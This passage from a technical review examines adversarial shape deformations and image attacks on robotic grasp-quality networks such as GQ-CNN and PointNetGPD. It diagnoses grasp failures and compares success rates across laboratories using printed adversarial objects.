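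| **Toy airplane** | 29.2 → 14.6 | 3.6 → 1.8 | 27 → 16 |
| **Mean of all 20** | 19.8 → 26.1 | 3.6 → 3.1 | 33 → 22 |

The attack improved the grasp on the camel by two of the three measures. It also halved the force needed to lift 1 kg with the grasp on the toy airplane. The next table shows how many of the 20 objects had a worse grasp by each measure.

| | Two fingers | Three fingers |
|---|---|---|
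| **Minimum force** | 14 | 16 |
| **Maximum mass** | 16 | 20 |
| **Maximum disturbance** | 16 | 16 |

If deformations were as likely to help as to harm, at least 14 of 20 objects would get worse about 6% of the time, and at least 16 less than 1% of the time. So the attack clearly tends to weaken grasps, but not reliably, and only nine objects got worse on all three two-finger measures. The results also lack a comparison with random deformations of the same size. These grasps were selected because they worked on the original shape, so almost any change might weaken them somewhat. In the GRT experiments, random deformations caused much of the damage.

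Before the attack, the three-finger grasps could lift more than the two-finger grasps, averaging 5.8 kg. After it, they averaged 3.1 kg, which is no more than the two-finger grasps could lift on their deformed objects.

The researchers also ran the attack with each score alone. Lowering only lift capability raised the minimum two-finger force on 18 objects, four more than the combined attack. This fits the idea that the combined search sacrifices some of its effect on lifting to reduce stability. It doesn't explain the toy airplane, where the lift-only attack also backfired, cutting the minimum force to 11.9 N. On the racquetball, the lift-only attack cut the minimum force from 21.9 to 7.4 N. Lifting by friction on vertical sides requires 8.2 N, so the deformed ball probably had a surface that the fingers could support from below.

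Individual rows may be unreliable, because the first two measures should agree and often don't. Friction grows in proportion to the squeeze, so the deformed knife, which needs 39.9 N to hold 1 kg, should hold only about 1.25 kg at 50 N, but it held 3.5 kg. Each object also has ten two-finger grasps but only one figure per measure, with no explanation of how the ten were combined. For the toy airplane, the same calculation predicts 1.7 kg before the attack and 3.4 kg after it, while the simulator gave 3.6 and 1.8. These numbers would fit almost perfectly if the airplane's two minimum forces were swapped in the table, which would mean the attack didn't backfire on the airplane. But other rows disagree just as badly, so the swap is only a guess.

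### How badly did the grasps fail?

At 50 N per finger, the two-finger gripper could still lift any of the deformed objects if it weighed 1.8 kg, and the three-finger gripper could if it weighed 1.5 kg. The attack mostly reduced the safety margin. A firmer grip is usually enough to hold these objects, unlike a steep wedge.

The objects were also much heavier than normal. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015), which introduced the YCB set, lists a tomato soup can at 349 g and a plastic strawberry at 18 g. If the required force is proportional to weight, the deformed soup can needs about 11 N per finger at its normal weight and the deformed strawberry only 0.6 N. Twelve of the 20 objects share a name with one in that list, and by this calculation all twelve would need less than 20 N after the attack. The researchers used Robotiq's two-finger 2F-85 gripper, whose weakest grip is 20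 N and strongest 235 N, according to the company's *Specifications* (2019). It should therefore still be able to lift all twelve with the spoiled grasps, as long as nothing knocks them.

### Two printed objects filled with lead

For a physical test, the researchers printed the tomato soup can and a bottle of Dabao SOD, a skin lotion, in both their original and deformed shapes. They hollowed out the prints, split them in half and added lead balls to bring each to 1 kg. A robot arm with the 2F-85 then used one chosen grasp per object. Gripping the lotion bottle with 30 N and the soup can with 20 N, it lifted both originals and dropped both deformed versions.

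The forces fall between the simulated requirements for the original and deformed shapes (27.9 and 32.8 N for the lotion bottle, 16.2 and 32.0 N for the soup can), so the test used grips at which the simulator predicts a difference. If the chosen grasps were typical, 40 N would probably have held all four prints. The forces weren't unreasonably low, though. Robotiq calculates the weight a gripper can lift as twice the force times the friction coefficient, divided by a safety factor, which is 2.4 in its example. For a 1 kg object and μ = 0.6, the required force is about 20 N.

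Two objects with one grasp each can't show how often the attack works. Even if the deformation made no difference and each grasp had a 50% chance of holding, both originals would hold and both deformed versions would fall in one of 16 such experiments. Robotiq says the gripper's force varies by about 10%, so a 30 N setting can produce 27 to 33 N. Both simulated force requirements for the lotion bottle are within that range, so variation in grip force alone could have made the deformed bottle fall. The soup can is better evidence because its two requirements are much further apart.

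The lead balls are another possible cause. Their position largely determines the centre of mass, so if they lay differently in the two prints or rolled during the lift, the deformed print could have swung loose regardless of its surface. Repeating each lift 20 times, with the balls glued in matching positions and at several grip forces, would be a fairly easy way to settle this.

### A network that still approved the grasps

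The researchers also had PointNetGPD rate the grasps before and after the attack. This network classifies a grasp as good or bad from the 3D points between the gripper's fingers. It still rated many grasps on the deformed objects as good, although most of them failed in the simulator, where a grasp failed if the object moved more than 3 cm or turned more than 10 degrees. *AdvGrasp* doesn't give the grip force or the load for this comparison. Both matter a great deal, since the same attack left most grasps able to hold 1 kg with a grip force of 50 N.

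The grasps that PointNetGPD rated as good but that failed in simulation are false positives. The search produced them without using PointNetGPD's output. It only made the grasps worse, and the network's rating often did not change.

This is unsurprising given how PointNetGPD learned to rate grasps. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2018) trained it on 350,000 grasps of 47 YCB objects. To label a grasp, they started with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and raised it until the grasp became antipodal. Grasps that needed less friction scored higher. They then added 1% of a second score, which measures how well the contacts resist forces, ignoring friction and torque. In the two-class version, a grasp counts as good if its score exceeds 1/0.6, which roughly means that it is antipodal at a friction coefficient of 0.6.

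Neither score includes the object's weight, its centre of mass or the grip force. If a deformation makes both gripped sides lean by 20 degrees, so that the object narrows towards the top, the grasp is still antipodal at any friction coefficient above 0.36 and gets the highest possible friction score. But at a coefficient of 0.6, each finger now has to press with 22 N to lift 1 kg, instead of 8.2 N, so a gripper set to 20 N drops the object. A network that reproduced its training label perfectly would still predict the wrong outcome.

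Neither PointNetGPD's input nor GQ-CNN's shows where the object's centre of mass is. Some of the false positives may be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the centre of mass. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the two-class version of PointNetGPD matched the label for 92% of grasps when it had points from all around the object and 85% when it had points from one side.

These false positives also don't show that a robot using PointNetGPD would have dropped the objects. Such a robot rates many candidate grasps and carries out the highest-rated one, which might not have been the grasp that no longer held.

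### Spoiling one grasp or all of them

If Q(g, O) is the quality of grasp g on object O, *AdvGrasp* looks for a shape

O′ = arg min Q(g₀, O)

where g₀ is the grasp chosen in advance. To make an object hard to grasp, a search would have to find

O′ = arg min [max over g of Q(g, O)]

which means lowering the quality of whichever grasp is currently best. Wang and colleagues came closer to this second problem in 2019 by lowering a percentile over many grasps.

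A search for adversarial shapes can spoil a grasp on a box by tilting the two patches where the fingers land. The gripper could then move 3 cm along the box, where the sides may still be flat and parallel, or turn 90 degrees and use the other pair of sides. The robot in the *AdvGrasp* tests did neither, because it had to repeat the original grasp.

Household objects can usually be grasped in many ways. The 20 objects come from a dataset that Fang, Wang and colleagues first described in *GraspNet* (2019), when it had 88 objects. They calculated between 1.5 and 2.5 million grasps for each scene of about ten objects and labelled roughly a third of them positive. Many of these are nearly identical, but the good ones are not confined to one spot. When a real robot tried 100 randomly chosen grasps with the top score on each of ten objects, it succeeded 98% of the time on a banana and 93% on a toy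 camel, both among the objects that *AdvGrasp* deformed.

Reshaping an object near one pair of contacts would not affect most of the object's grasps. Small objects may be an exception. Two fingertips cover much of a strawberry, for example, so a deformation there could spoil most of its grasps at once. A shift in the centre of mass affects every grasp, but it can improve some and worsen others.

AdvGrasp-20 already contains what is needed for a first check of whether a deformed object is hard to grasp. After a search has deformed an object to spoil one of its ten two-finger grasps, the researchers could replay the other nine. If eight still held, the object would not be hard to grasp. They could also run Dex-Net 2.0 again on the deformed object and check whether the grasp it now rates highest holds.

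A robot can also look for the remaining good grasps by trial and error. *Exploratory Grasping* (Danielczuk, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) treats each position in which an object can rest as a separate problem, in which every candidate grasp has an unknown chance of success. The robot tries grasps that have worked or that it has rarely tried, and after each success it drops the object so that it lands in a new position. On two awkward real objects, 200 attempts raised the success rate by 45% compared with Dex-Net. These objects evidently had better grasps than the ones Dex-Net chose, and a robot using this method would soon abandon a single grasp that reshaping had spoiled.

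The robot would have to try far more candidate grasps before anyone could conclude that a deformed object has no good grasp left. Fu, Danielczuk and Balakrishna (2021), in *LEGS*, extend the method to thousands of grasps per object by focusing on a small set of promising ones and replacing those that perform poorly. The program also estimates when it can stop searching with high confidence. If such a search found no reliable grasp on the deformed soup can, that would be good evidence that the can had become hard to hold with that gripper.

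## When a highly rated grasp fails, what was wrong?

A long enough search can find the good grasps that remain on a deformed object, but finding them doesn't explain why a planner gave its top score to a bad one. *AdvGrasp* shows an example from the GraspNet dataset in which a high-scoring grasp fails and a low-scoring one succeeds. The network may have scored the grasp wrongly despite clear data on the surface, the camera may have missed a part of the object that affected the grasp, the physics behind the training labels may have been wrong, or the fingers may have closed somewhere other than planned.

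Five numbers are enough to tell these faults apart:

- Q is the network's score for the grasp.
- B is the score that a perfectly trained network would give from the same image.
- S is the training label, 1 or 0, calculated for the planned grasp on the object's true mesh.
- S′ is the result of the same physics at the position the fingers really reached.
- R is 1 if the robot held the object and 0 if it dropped it.

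The planner's error is then a sum of four differences:

Q − R = (Q − B) + (B − S) + (S − S′) + (S′ − R)

In a false positive, Q is close to 1 and R is 0, so the differences add up to nearly 1. These made-up values show cases in which one fault accounts for almost all of the error:

| Fault | Q | B | S | S′ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network misjudged a visible surface** | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
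| **Camera missed the relevant geometry** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot missed its target** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Physics was wrong** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The easiest check is to rescore the planned grasp on the true mesh, which gives S. If S is 1, the next step is to measure where the fingers closed on the object and rescore the grasp at that position. A score of 0 means the robot missed. If the score is still 1, the physics model must be wrong, and repeating the grasp in a simulator with different friction values, weights and fingertip shapes can show which assumption failed.

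If S is 0, the physics predicted the drop, so the fault lies with the network or the camera. Nobody can calculate B exactly, but a substitute is to keep every surface the camera saw, replace the rest of the mesh with something plain, such as flat vertical sides, and recalculate the label. If the label changes to 1, the network's prediction was reasonable, because the failure depended on geometry the camera couldn't see. If it stays at 0, the visible surface was enough to rule out the grasp. Running the network on a noise-free image of the true mesh would then show whether the error came from camera noise or from the network itself.

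Two faults can also combine to cause a failure. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, the gripper drops the cube with 10-degree pyramids if it is misaligned by 2 degrees, although neither the low friction nor the misalignment would be enough alone. The label assumes a coefficient of around 0.5, so S and S′ are both 1 and the failure looks like an error in the physics. If the coefficient had already been corrected to 0.2, S would still be 1 but S′ would be 0, and the failure would look like an error in the robot's aim.

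### What a depth camera sees of a shallow pyramid

Suppose a pyramid with 10-degree slopes covers one 40 mm face of a cube. Its tip is 20 mm in from each edge of the face, so it rises 20 mm × tan(10°), or about 3.5 mm.

If the pyramid points straight up at a camera 70 cm away, the camera should just be able to detect it. Consumer depth cameras typically have a random error of 1 to 2 mm per pixel at this distance, so the tip stands out by around twice the noise in a single pixel. A planner can also estimate the slope of a side by fitting a plane to many pixels. If each pixel covers 1.2 mm, one side fills about 280 pixels, and with independent errors of 1.5 mm, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1 degree.

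But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors. In the noise model for Dex-Net 2.0, Mahler and colleagues multiply all the distances in an image by one random factor and then add errors that vary smoothly across it. The common factor hardly matters here, because a 1% error changes the pyramid's height by only 0.035 mm. The smooth errors matter more. If they extend over patches about 10 mm wide, the 280 pixels are worth only about four independent measurements. The uncertainty in the slope then grows to around 9 degrees, so the pyramid could easily be mistaken for a flat face.

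However, a gripper that reaches down from above pinches the cube's sides and never touches a pyramid on the top face. An overhead camera barely sees those sides. If the pyramid is on a side face, its upper slope appears from above as a sliver 40 mm long and at most 3.5 mm wide, or about three pixels. The left and right slopes appear edge-on, as a slight bulge in the cube's outline, and the lower slope is hidden. In GQ-CNN's 32 × 32 image, the sliver is only about one pixel wide if the image spans 10 cm.

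Moving the camera to one side doesn't solve this, because a single camera can see at most one of two parallel, opposite faces. *Simultaneous Object Reconstruction and Grasp Prediction* (2021) describes a network that uses a depth image to predict both the hidden back surface and the quality of possible grasps. This should help with familiar shapes, but a network trained on thousands of ordinary boxes would presumably predict a flat back for the altered cube too. Adding cameras is safer, and the six that Goel and colleagues simulated should have left few large surfaces unseen.

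Poor visibility probably isn't the main reason why robots drop the altered cube. At ordinary friction, Dex-Net's physics rates a grasp on a 10-degree slope as nearly certain to hold, so a perfect view would hardly change the score. Slopes of 30 degrees would change it much more, but a pyramid that steep rises 11.5 mm and makes a bulge almost ten camera pixels wide. So slopes shallow enough for an overhead camera to miss are mostly too shallow to affect the score much. Hidden geometry is a bigger problem on objects with hollow or unbalanced undersides.

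### How well do physics scores predict real grasps?

An experiment can test the physics alone only if it removes the other three faults. Rubert, Kappler and colleagues came close in *Predicting Grasp Success in the Real World* (2019). They 3D-printed accurate copies of virtual objects, so the shapes were known exactly. A visual tracking system guided two robots to the planned grasps, and the researchers then recalculated the scores for the positions the robots actually reached. They collected more than 1,700 real grasps with two kinds of three-fingered hand.

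The researchers tested seven scores, including the volume of the convex hull of contact wrenches and the distance between the centre of the contacts and the object's centre of mass. They left out the Ferrari-Canny score because an earlier study had found it highly correlated with other scores, especially the hull's volume. A classifier trained on the real outcomes used the seven scores to predict whether a grasp would succeed. It was right for 80% of grasps similar to those in its training data and 70% of completely new ones. A two-stage version reached 85% and 80%, respectively.

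So even with a known shape and a measured grasp position, predictions from these scores were wrong in at least 15% of cases. A planner that uses such scores without correcting them against real outcomes would probably do worse. Adding the scores together is unlikely to be the best correction, since Rubert, Kappler and colleagues (2017) had already found in *On the relevance of grasp metrics for predicting grasp success* that non-linear classifiers fit the data best.

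The 2019 study also tested two other ways of labelling grasps. One was to simulate the hand closing on the object 30 times, with the object in a slightly different position each time. In the other, at least five people recruited online looked at pictures of each grasp and judged whether it looked stable. Both methods rejected bad grasps well, but the grasps they approved had a low success rate. This is a problem for a planner because it acts only on the grasps it approves.

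The simulator included neither gravity nor a table, so it could count a grasp as successful if it squeezed an object firmly but couldn't lift it. According to Rubert and colleagues, most traditional scores cover only what happens after the fingers have made contact, although an object can shift or turn while the fingers are closing. In *Physically-based Grasp Quality Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Iwamoto and colleagues (2012) simulated that movement as well, starting from many slightly different positions, and tested the resulting scores against real grasps.

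The Ferrari-Canny score, ε, poorly predicted which grasps would tolerate errors in the object's position in Weisz and Allen's *Pose Error Robust Grasping from Contact Wrench Space Metrics* (2012). They took the five highest-scoring grasps on each of 96 virtual tools, such as hammers and screwdrivers, and simulated each grasp with the object in 18,081 positions that were off by up to 10 mm in each direction and 20 degrees of rotation. For 72 of the 96 tools, the grasp with the highest planned ε was not the one that kept ε above 0.001 in the largest share of these positions.

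Weisz and Allen then tried both choices on ten real objects with a three-fingered hand, deliberately placing the hand slightly wrong each time:

| Objects | Grasp with the highest ε | Grasp most tolerant of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Five light, roughly cylindrical objects** | 47 of 50 held | 50 of 50 held |
| **Five larger, more complex objects** | 16 of 43 held | 35 of 43 held |
| **All ten** | 63 of 93 held | 85 of 93 held |

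On the simple objects, the hand could wrap its fingers most of the way around, and either grasp worked. The results on the complex objects are probably a better guide to how a parallel-jaw gripper would perform, since it can't wrap around anything.

The test favoured the tolerant grasps, because Weisz and Allen drew the real placement errors from the same range they had used to rank the grasps. A robot whose errors are larger, or of a different kind, would benefit less. Weisz and Allen also covered the hand in rubbery shelf liner to match a simulated friction coefficient of 2.0. At that value, the friction cone has a half-angle of 63 degrees, so a finger can push on almost any slope without slipping. Their results therefore show how much placement matters, but not how well the score predicts slipping on smooth plastic.

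Other wrench-based scores have similar accuracy. In *Evaluating the Quality of Non-Prehensile Balancing Grasps* (2018), Krug, Bekiroglu and colleagues studied grasps that support an object without clamping it. Their score predicted real outcomes with up to 84% accuracy, which they say is in line with results for ordinary force-closure grasps.

### What GQ-CNN inherits from its labels

Dex-Net 2.0 partly corrects the weakness that Weisz and Allen found. Mahler and colleagues describe their robust grasp quality as a variant of Weisz and Allen's measure that also includes uncertainty in friction and gripper position. Any errors that remain in the physics model still carry over to GQ-CNN.

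Suppose the physics calculation gives 100 similar grasps the label 1, for success, but 20 of them would fail on a real robot. A perfectly trained network scores all 100 close to 1. Training it on a million more examples labeled by the same calculation pushes all 100 scores closer to 1, including those of the 20 bad grasps. The extra examples don't help the network predict real drops, and a test set labeled the same way won't reveal the problem because its labels contain the same errors.

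One such error concerns balance. Mahler and colleagues gave every training object a mass of 1 kg, centred in its bounding box, because some of the meshes had gaps in their surfaces. This is a reasonable approximation for a box or a bottle, but a 30 cm hammer might balance 8 cm from its middle, towards the head. If the hammer weighs 0.5 kg and two fingers grip it in the middle, gravity exerts a torque of about 0.4 newton-metres, roughly five times what two flat pads, each 2 cm across, can resist when they press with 10 N. Because the label is computed as if the hammer balanced at its middle, a grasp that lets the head swing down can be labelled a success.

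PointNetGPD's misratings of the objects in *AdvGrasp* may have a similar cause.

These errors seem to cause few drops on ordinary objects. In Mahler and colleagues' test with household objects, GQ-CNN rated 69 grasps as likely to succeed and only one failed, so the true rate of false positives is at most about 8%. Most such grasps can probably tolerate some error, unlike those on the altered shapes.

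Wang and colleagues' altered cubes and cuboctahedra, which had a 13% success rate, look like a case of wrong physics if slippery fingertips caused the drops. One simple test would be to lay a flat piece of the printed plastic on a plate made of the fingertip material, then tilt the plate until the plastic slides. The friction coefficient μ is the tangent of that angle, so the plastic would slide at about 27 degrees if μ is 0.5 and at about 11 degrees if μ is 0.2. A result near 11 degrees would make low friction a convincing explanation, while a result near 27 degrees would suggest that the slopes or the robot's aim caused the drops.

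Training on real attempts would avoid errors from the physics model, but it is slow. Mahler and colleagues mention a project in which up to 14 robots took more than two months to record over 800,000 attempts. Simulated labels are so much faster to produce that correcting them with a few thousand real grasps may make more sense than replacing them.

### When the fingers land in the wrong place

Even a perfect score is of little use if the robot carries out a different grasp from the one scored. An error of 0.1 degrees at a joint 80 cm from the fingertips moves them by 1.4 mm. *Kinematic Noise Propagation and Grasp Quality Evaluation* shows that small random errors in joint angles can affect one grasp much more than another, lowering both its probability of force closure and its expected Ferrari-Canny score. Whether a set of contact points is a good choice can therefore depend on the arm's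 posture.

A robot arm can also move consistently and still miss. One arm in Rubert and colleagues' experiments returned to a position to within 0.1 mm. But if the software's estimate of the camera's position relative to the arm is off by 3 mm, every grasp lands 3 mm off in much the same direction. Dex-Net averages over random errors, which protects a grasp only if the misses fall within the assumed range.

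The best check is to track the fingers and the object, as Rubert and colleagues did. Without a tracking system, someone could guide the gripper to the planned contact points by hand, then let the robot close its fingers and lift. If the object now stays in the gripper in, say, 18 of 20 attempts instead of 5, the robot had been missing those points. If it still falls, the score was wrong for that grasp.

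### One pixel and a small sphere

The clearest way to expose a fault in the network alone is to change only the image while keeping the object and grasp the same. The training label depends on the mesh, so it can't change. If the score changes a great deal, the fault is in the network.

Alharthi and Brandão (2024) carried out attacks of this kind in *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks*. One attack changed a single pixel of the image, and another added a small, barely visible sphere to the scene. According to *AdvGrasp*, both reduced the predicted quality of grasps without changing the object's shape.

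The single pixel is stronger evidence of a fault than the sphere. In an image the size of GQ-CNN's, it is one of 1,024 values, and real depth cameras often get individual pixels wrong. If the network had learned to evaluate surfaces, it would use the surrounding pixels, and one wrong value would have little effect on its score. A sphere is a real object, so a lower score might be correct if the sphere lay where a finger had to go. The lower score is clear evidence of a fault only if the sphere is out of the gripper's way.

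Such attacks leave the physical grasp as good as before, so they can't be used to find objects that are hard to hold, but they are useful for diagnosis for the same reason.

However, a lower score for a good grasp is a false negative rather than a false positive. To make a robot drop something, the changed pixel would have to lower every good grasp's score below a bad grasp's. This may be difficult with GQ-CNN because the program crops and rotates the image separately for each candidate grasp. The pixel lands in a different place each time, so a change that sharply lowers one grasp's score may have little effect on another's.

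The two patch methods for keeping robots away from human hands raise scores instead. The patch in *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* uses only colour and also lowers the scores of nearby objects. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* adds a depth patch, and treats grasping networks as more sensitive to changes in depth than in colour.

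The colour patch is better evidence of a fault in the network than the depth patch, because repainting a surface doesn't change its shape. A depth patch shows the network a different shape, for which a different score may be correct. The 2026 method limits depth changes according to the sensor's noise only when it refines the patch to fit a hand. The initial patch can differ from the real surface by much more than this limit.

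A search for a false positive could combine the one-pixel attack with the label calculation. It would start with a grasp that has the label 0 and a low score, then look for a change to a single pixel that raises the score above 0.9. Any such change would reveal a network error, because the label, calculated from physics, would still indicate a drop. The search wouldn't need a robot or a new shape.

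## Do other grasping networks fail on the same shapes?

A one-pixel attack can show that the network is at fault, because it changes the image but not the object. Testing another network on the same object can also show this. If one planner's grasps fail and another's reliably lift the object with the same gripper, the object has a good grasp that the first planner missed. If both planners' grasps fail, the shape may be hard to hold, or the planners may share a weakness.

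Comparing grasping networks on the same shapes requires objects that several laboratories can print, but few researchers use such objects. YCB objects appear 29 times in the studies that *Deep Learning Approaches to Grasp Synthesis* (2022) reviews, while EGAD and Dex-Net objects appear only twice each.

### Eight objects chosen by hand

The Dex-Net objects that other groups have tried most often are the eight 3D prints from the 2017 tests: a bar clamp, a gearbox, a vase, a pawn, a turbine housing, a nozzle and two machine parts. Mahler and colleagues chose them by hand rather than with a search. They wanted awkward geometry, but each object also had to fit the workspace, weigh less than 250 g and rise more than 1 cm above the table. They didn't select shapes that had fooled a network, so there is no particular reason to expect false positives on these objects.

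Dex-Net's best-known result on these objects, a 93% success rate, comes from a GQ-CNN that had been trained on them. Its training used all 1,500 Dex-Net meshes and then 189,000 synthetic examples of the eight objects. The researchers also used the eight objects to set the planners' parameters. Their comparison doesn't include the standard GQ-CNN without the extra training, so it doesn't show how well Dex-Net grasps these objects when it hasn't been trained on them. The standard network succeeded in 80% of 50 attempts on ten household objects that weren't in its training data.

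Later papers sometimes mention 13 adversarial objects. *Grasp Learning* (2022), a review, lists 13 such models in the Dex-Net release and describes them as the most important part of the release because any laboratory can print them. The extra five may be the printed adversarial objects used in the suction tests in *Dex-Net 3.0*.

### Several planners on one robot

The best-controlled comparison is in the original Dex-Net 2.0 tests. Mahler and colleagues ran each planner 80 times on the eight objects, with the same robot and silicone fingertips, and didn't tell the operators which planner was running. The planners sampled candidate grasps the same way and differed only in how they ranked them, except for the system that matched camera data to stored meshes.

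The last two columns of the table are counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Planner | Training on the eight objects | Success rate | Grasps rated above 50% | Of these, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | None | 58% | – | – |
| **Random forest** | Synthetic images | 75% | 4 | 0 |
| **Support vector machine** | Synthetic images | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| **GQ-CNN, real grasps only** | 400 real attempts | 80% | 80 | 16 |
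| **GQ-CNN, eight objects only** | Synthetic images | 83% | 35 | 3 |
| **GQ-CNN, 1,500 meshes first** | Synthetic images | 93% | 34 | 2 |
| **Matching to stored meshes** | Exact meshes | 95% | – | – |

Even the random baseline succeeded more than half the time, so this gripper has many workable grasps on these shapes. The random forest dropped the object about 20 times and the best GQ-CNN about six times. Both had trained on the same synthetic images of the eight objects, so most of the random forest's drops came from ranking grasps poorly rather than from the shapes.

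The number of false positives ranges from 0 to 16, but this is a poor measure of how easily each network is fooled. The networks trained on synthetic labels learned a strict standard, a robust quality above 0.002. The best of them rated 46 of its chosen grasps below 50%, and 42 of those held anyway. The network trained on real attempts learned to predict whether the robot would keep hold of the object, which probably happened in more than half of its training grasps, so it gave high scores much more readily. A fairer test would count the drops among each network's 34 most confident grasps.

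The suction tests support the same conclusion. When the robot knew the exact shape and position of the adversarial objects and chose grasps with a physics-based score, it succeeded in 92% of 75 attempts, compared with 58% for the network that worked from depth images. Good suction grasps evidently existed, so most of the extra failures must have come from the camera, the network or errors in position.

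### The same objects in other laboratories

Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, printed the same eight objects to test GG-CNN, which had not trained on any of them. The robot lifted the object in 67 of 80 attempts when it planned from a single image. It succeeded in 65 when it kept correcting its aim as it descended, and in 66 when someone also moved the object during the attempt.

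*GKNet* (2021) describes a network that marks the two points where the fingers should close. This network had also trained on the Cornell images and not on the eight objects, but it succeeded in 76 of 80 attempts. Two of the four failures were on the same machine part.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PEGG-Net*, tested their network on all 13 objects. They trained it on Jacquard, a collection of about 54,000 simulated images of 11,000 objects, with labels from simulated grasps. It succeeded in 121 of 130 attempts on still objects, 117 of 130 on moving objects and 130 of 151 on objects in a heap. They write that the Dex-Net 2.0 tests also covered all 13, but Mahler and colleagues report results for only eight.

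GR-ConvNet is the least certain match. Kumra, Joshi and Sahin (2019), in *Antipodal Robotic Grasping using Generative Residual Convolutional Neural Network*, report 93 successes in 100 attempts on ten printed adversarial objects, but they don't say where the shapes came from, and the count matches neither the original eight nor the released 13. They still list their 93% next to GG-CNN's 84%, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues leave GR-ConvNet's entry for adversarial objects blank in their comparison.

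| Network | Training data | Gripper | Adversarial objects | Success | Success on household objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GQ-CNN** | Dex-Net meshes, then the eight | ABB YuMi, silicone fingertips | Dex-Net's eight | 93% of 80 | 80% of 50, without tuning on the eight |
| **GG-CNN** | Cornell | Kinova, two fingers | Dex-Net's eight | 67/80 (84%) | 110/120 (92%) |
| **GKNet** | Cornell | Custom-made | Dex-Net's eight | 76/80 (95%) | 210/220 (95%) |
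| **PEGG-Net** | Jacquard | Kinova, three fingers with one removed | Dex-Net's 13 | 121/130 (93%) | 135/140 (96%) |
| **GR-ConvNet** | Cornell or Jacquard | Baxter | Ten of unnamed origin | 93/100 (93%) | 334/350 (95%) |

### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

GG-CNN and GKNet look like the fairest pair to compare, because they used the same source of training images and the same eight test objects. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between their results only about 4% of the time. But the robots also differed in several ways that could matter as much as the networks.

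When the GG-CNN robot planned from a single image, its wrist camera was about 35 cm above the table. Morrison and colleagues limited its gripper's opening to about 70 mm to encourage precise grasps. The GKNet robot used a camera 1.2 m from the table and a gripper that opens to 200 mm. A wider opening makes it easier to lower the fingers without hitting the object, and collisions were among the most common failures in the Dex-Net 2.0 tests.

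An object's starting pose also affects the success rate. Morrison and colleagues shook each object in a box and tipped it out, while the GKNet team placed it in the camera's view. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time when a pawn stands upright and 50% when it lies on its side. If the pawn stands in half of the trials, the robot succeeds about 73% of the time. If someone stands it up in eight trials out of ten, the robot succeeds 86% of the time. That difference is larger than the gap between GG-CNN and GKNet.

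The studies also defined success differently. Dex-Net's robot had to lift the object, carry it and keep hold of it while shaking it. GG-CNN's robot only had to lift it to the starting height, and GKNet's robot had to hold it in the air for three seconds. A grasp that would lose the object during shaking could still pass the other two tests.

A less accurate arm lowers the success rate even with the same network and objects. When Morrison and colleagues added artificial errors to the arm's movements, success on the eight objects fell from 81% to 68% at the largest error, although the robot was still using its camera to correct its aim.

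Comparing each robot's results on adversarial and household objects removes many of these differences. On average, the four networks from outside Berkeley had a success rate about 3 percentage points lower on the adversarial objects, barely more than chance could explain. So there is little sign that these printed objects are a serious problem for later networks, even ones that never trained on them. The objects are also a weak test of whether networks share failures, because there are so few failures to compare. GKNet's worst result, 8 out of 10 on one machine part, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

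### Harder shapes from EGAD

EGAD's 49 test objects cause many more failures. *Evaluating Gaussian Grasp Maps for Generative Grasping Models* (Prew, Breckon and colleagues, 2022) tested each object 20 times with a low-cost WidowX arm and a network trained on Jacquard. The robot succeeded in 77% of the 980 attempts, compared with 58% for GG-CNN in the original EGAD tests. The gap is far too large to be chance, but Prew and colleagues say the two results aren't directly comparable.

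One change to the procedure could explain the whole gap. In the original EGAD tests, the object was moved to a new random position only after a success, while Prew and colleagues also moved it after each failure. Suppose a network always succeeds in 70% of an object's positions and succeeds 30% of the time in the rest. With a new position after every attempt, the success rate is 79%. If the object stays where it is after each failure, the robot spends more of its attempts on the bad positions, and the rate falls to 59%. The real effect was probably smaller, since a failed grasp often nudges the object.

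Smaller objects may have made grasping harder for the WidowX. Its gripper opens only 3 cm, compared with 7.5 cm in the original tests. If Prew and colleagues followed the EGAD rule for scaling, the smallest dimension of each print was at most 24 mm instead of 60 mm. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers can miss the centre of a 60 mm ball by about 13 mm and still hold it, compared with only about 5 mm for a 24 mm ball.

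In both studies, success generally fell as the calculated difficulty rose, which suggests that the shapes themselves account for some of the failures. But at least some of the low scores came from a particular combination of planner and robot. GG-CNN's robot did badly on C1 and D1 because its fingers stopped too high, while Prew and colleagues saw very few failures from wrong depth. Their robot did badly on B3 and D4 because the wide plates of its gripper hit the objects, and they think a narrower gripper could have carried out the same grasps.

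### Two planners and two people with the same jaws

In *AnyGrasp*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran Dex-Net 4.0 and their own planner, also called AnyGrasp, on the same robot, with the 13 Dex-Net objects and EGAD's 49 together. AnyGrasp can propose grasps from any direction, but for safety the robot only used those within 25 degrees of vertical. Two volunteers picked up the same objects with a hand-held two-finger jaw that had the same opening width as the robot's gripper and the same table-tennis rubber on its tips. They weren't allowed to adjust a grasp after touching the object.

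On more than 300 everyday objects, AnyGrasp succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, Dex-Net 4.0 in 72.2% and the volunteers in 93.9%. On the 62 adversarial objects, both planners did worse, while the volunteers' success rate stayed steady.

This is good evidence that a two-finger gripper can reliably grasp most of these shapes, at least with rubber on the fingertips. It doesn't show that the planners' networks misjudged the shapes. Fang and colleagues mainly blame the lack of feedback between attempts. After a failure, the robot would try the same thing again, whereas a person could try something else. The volunteers also had two eyes and could move their heads.

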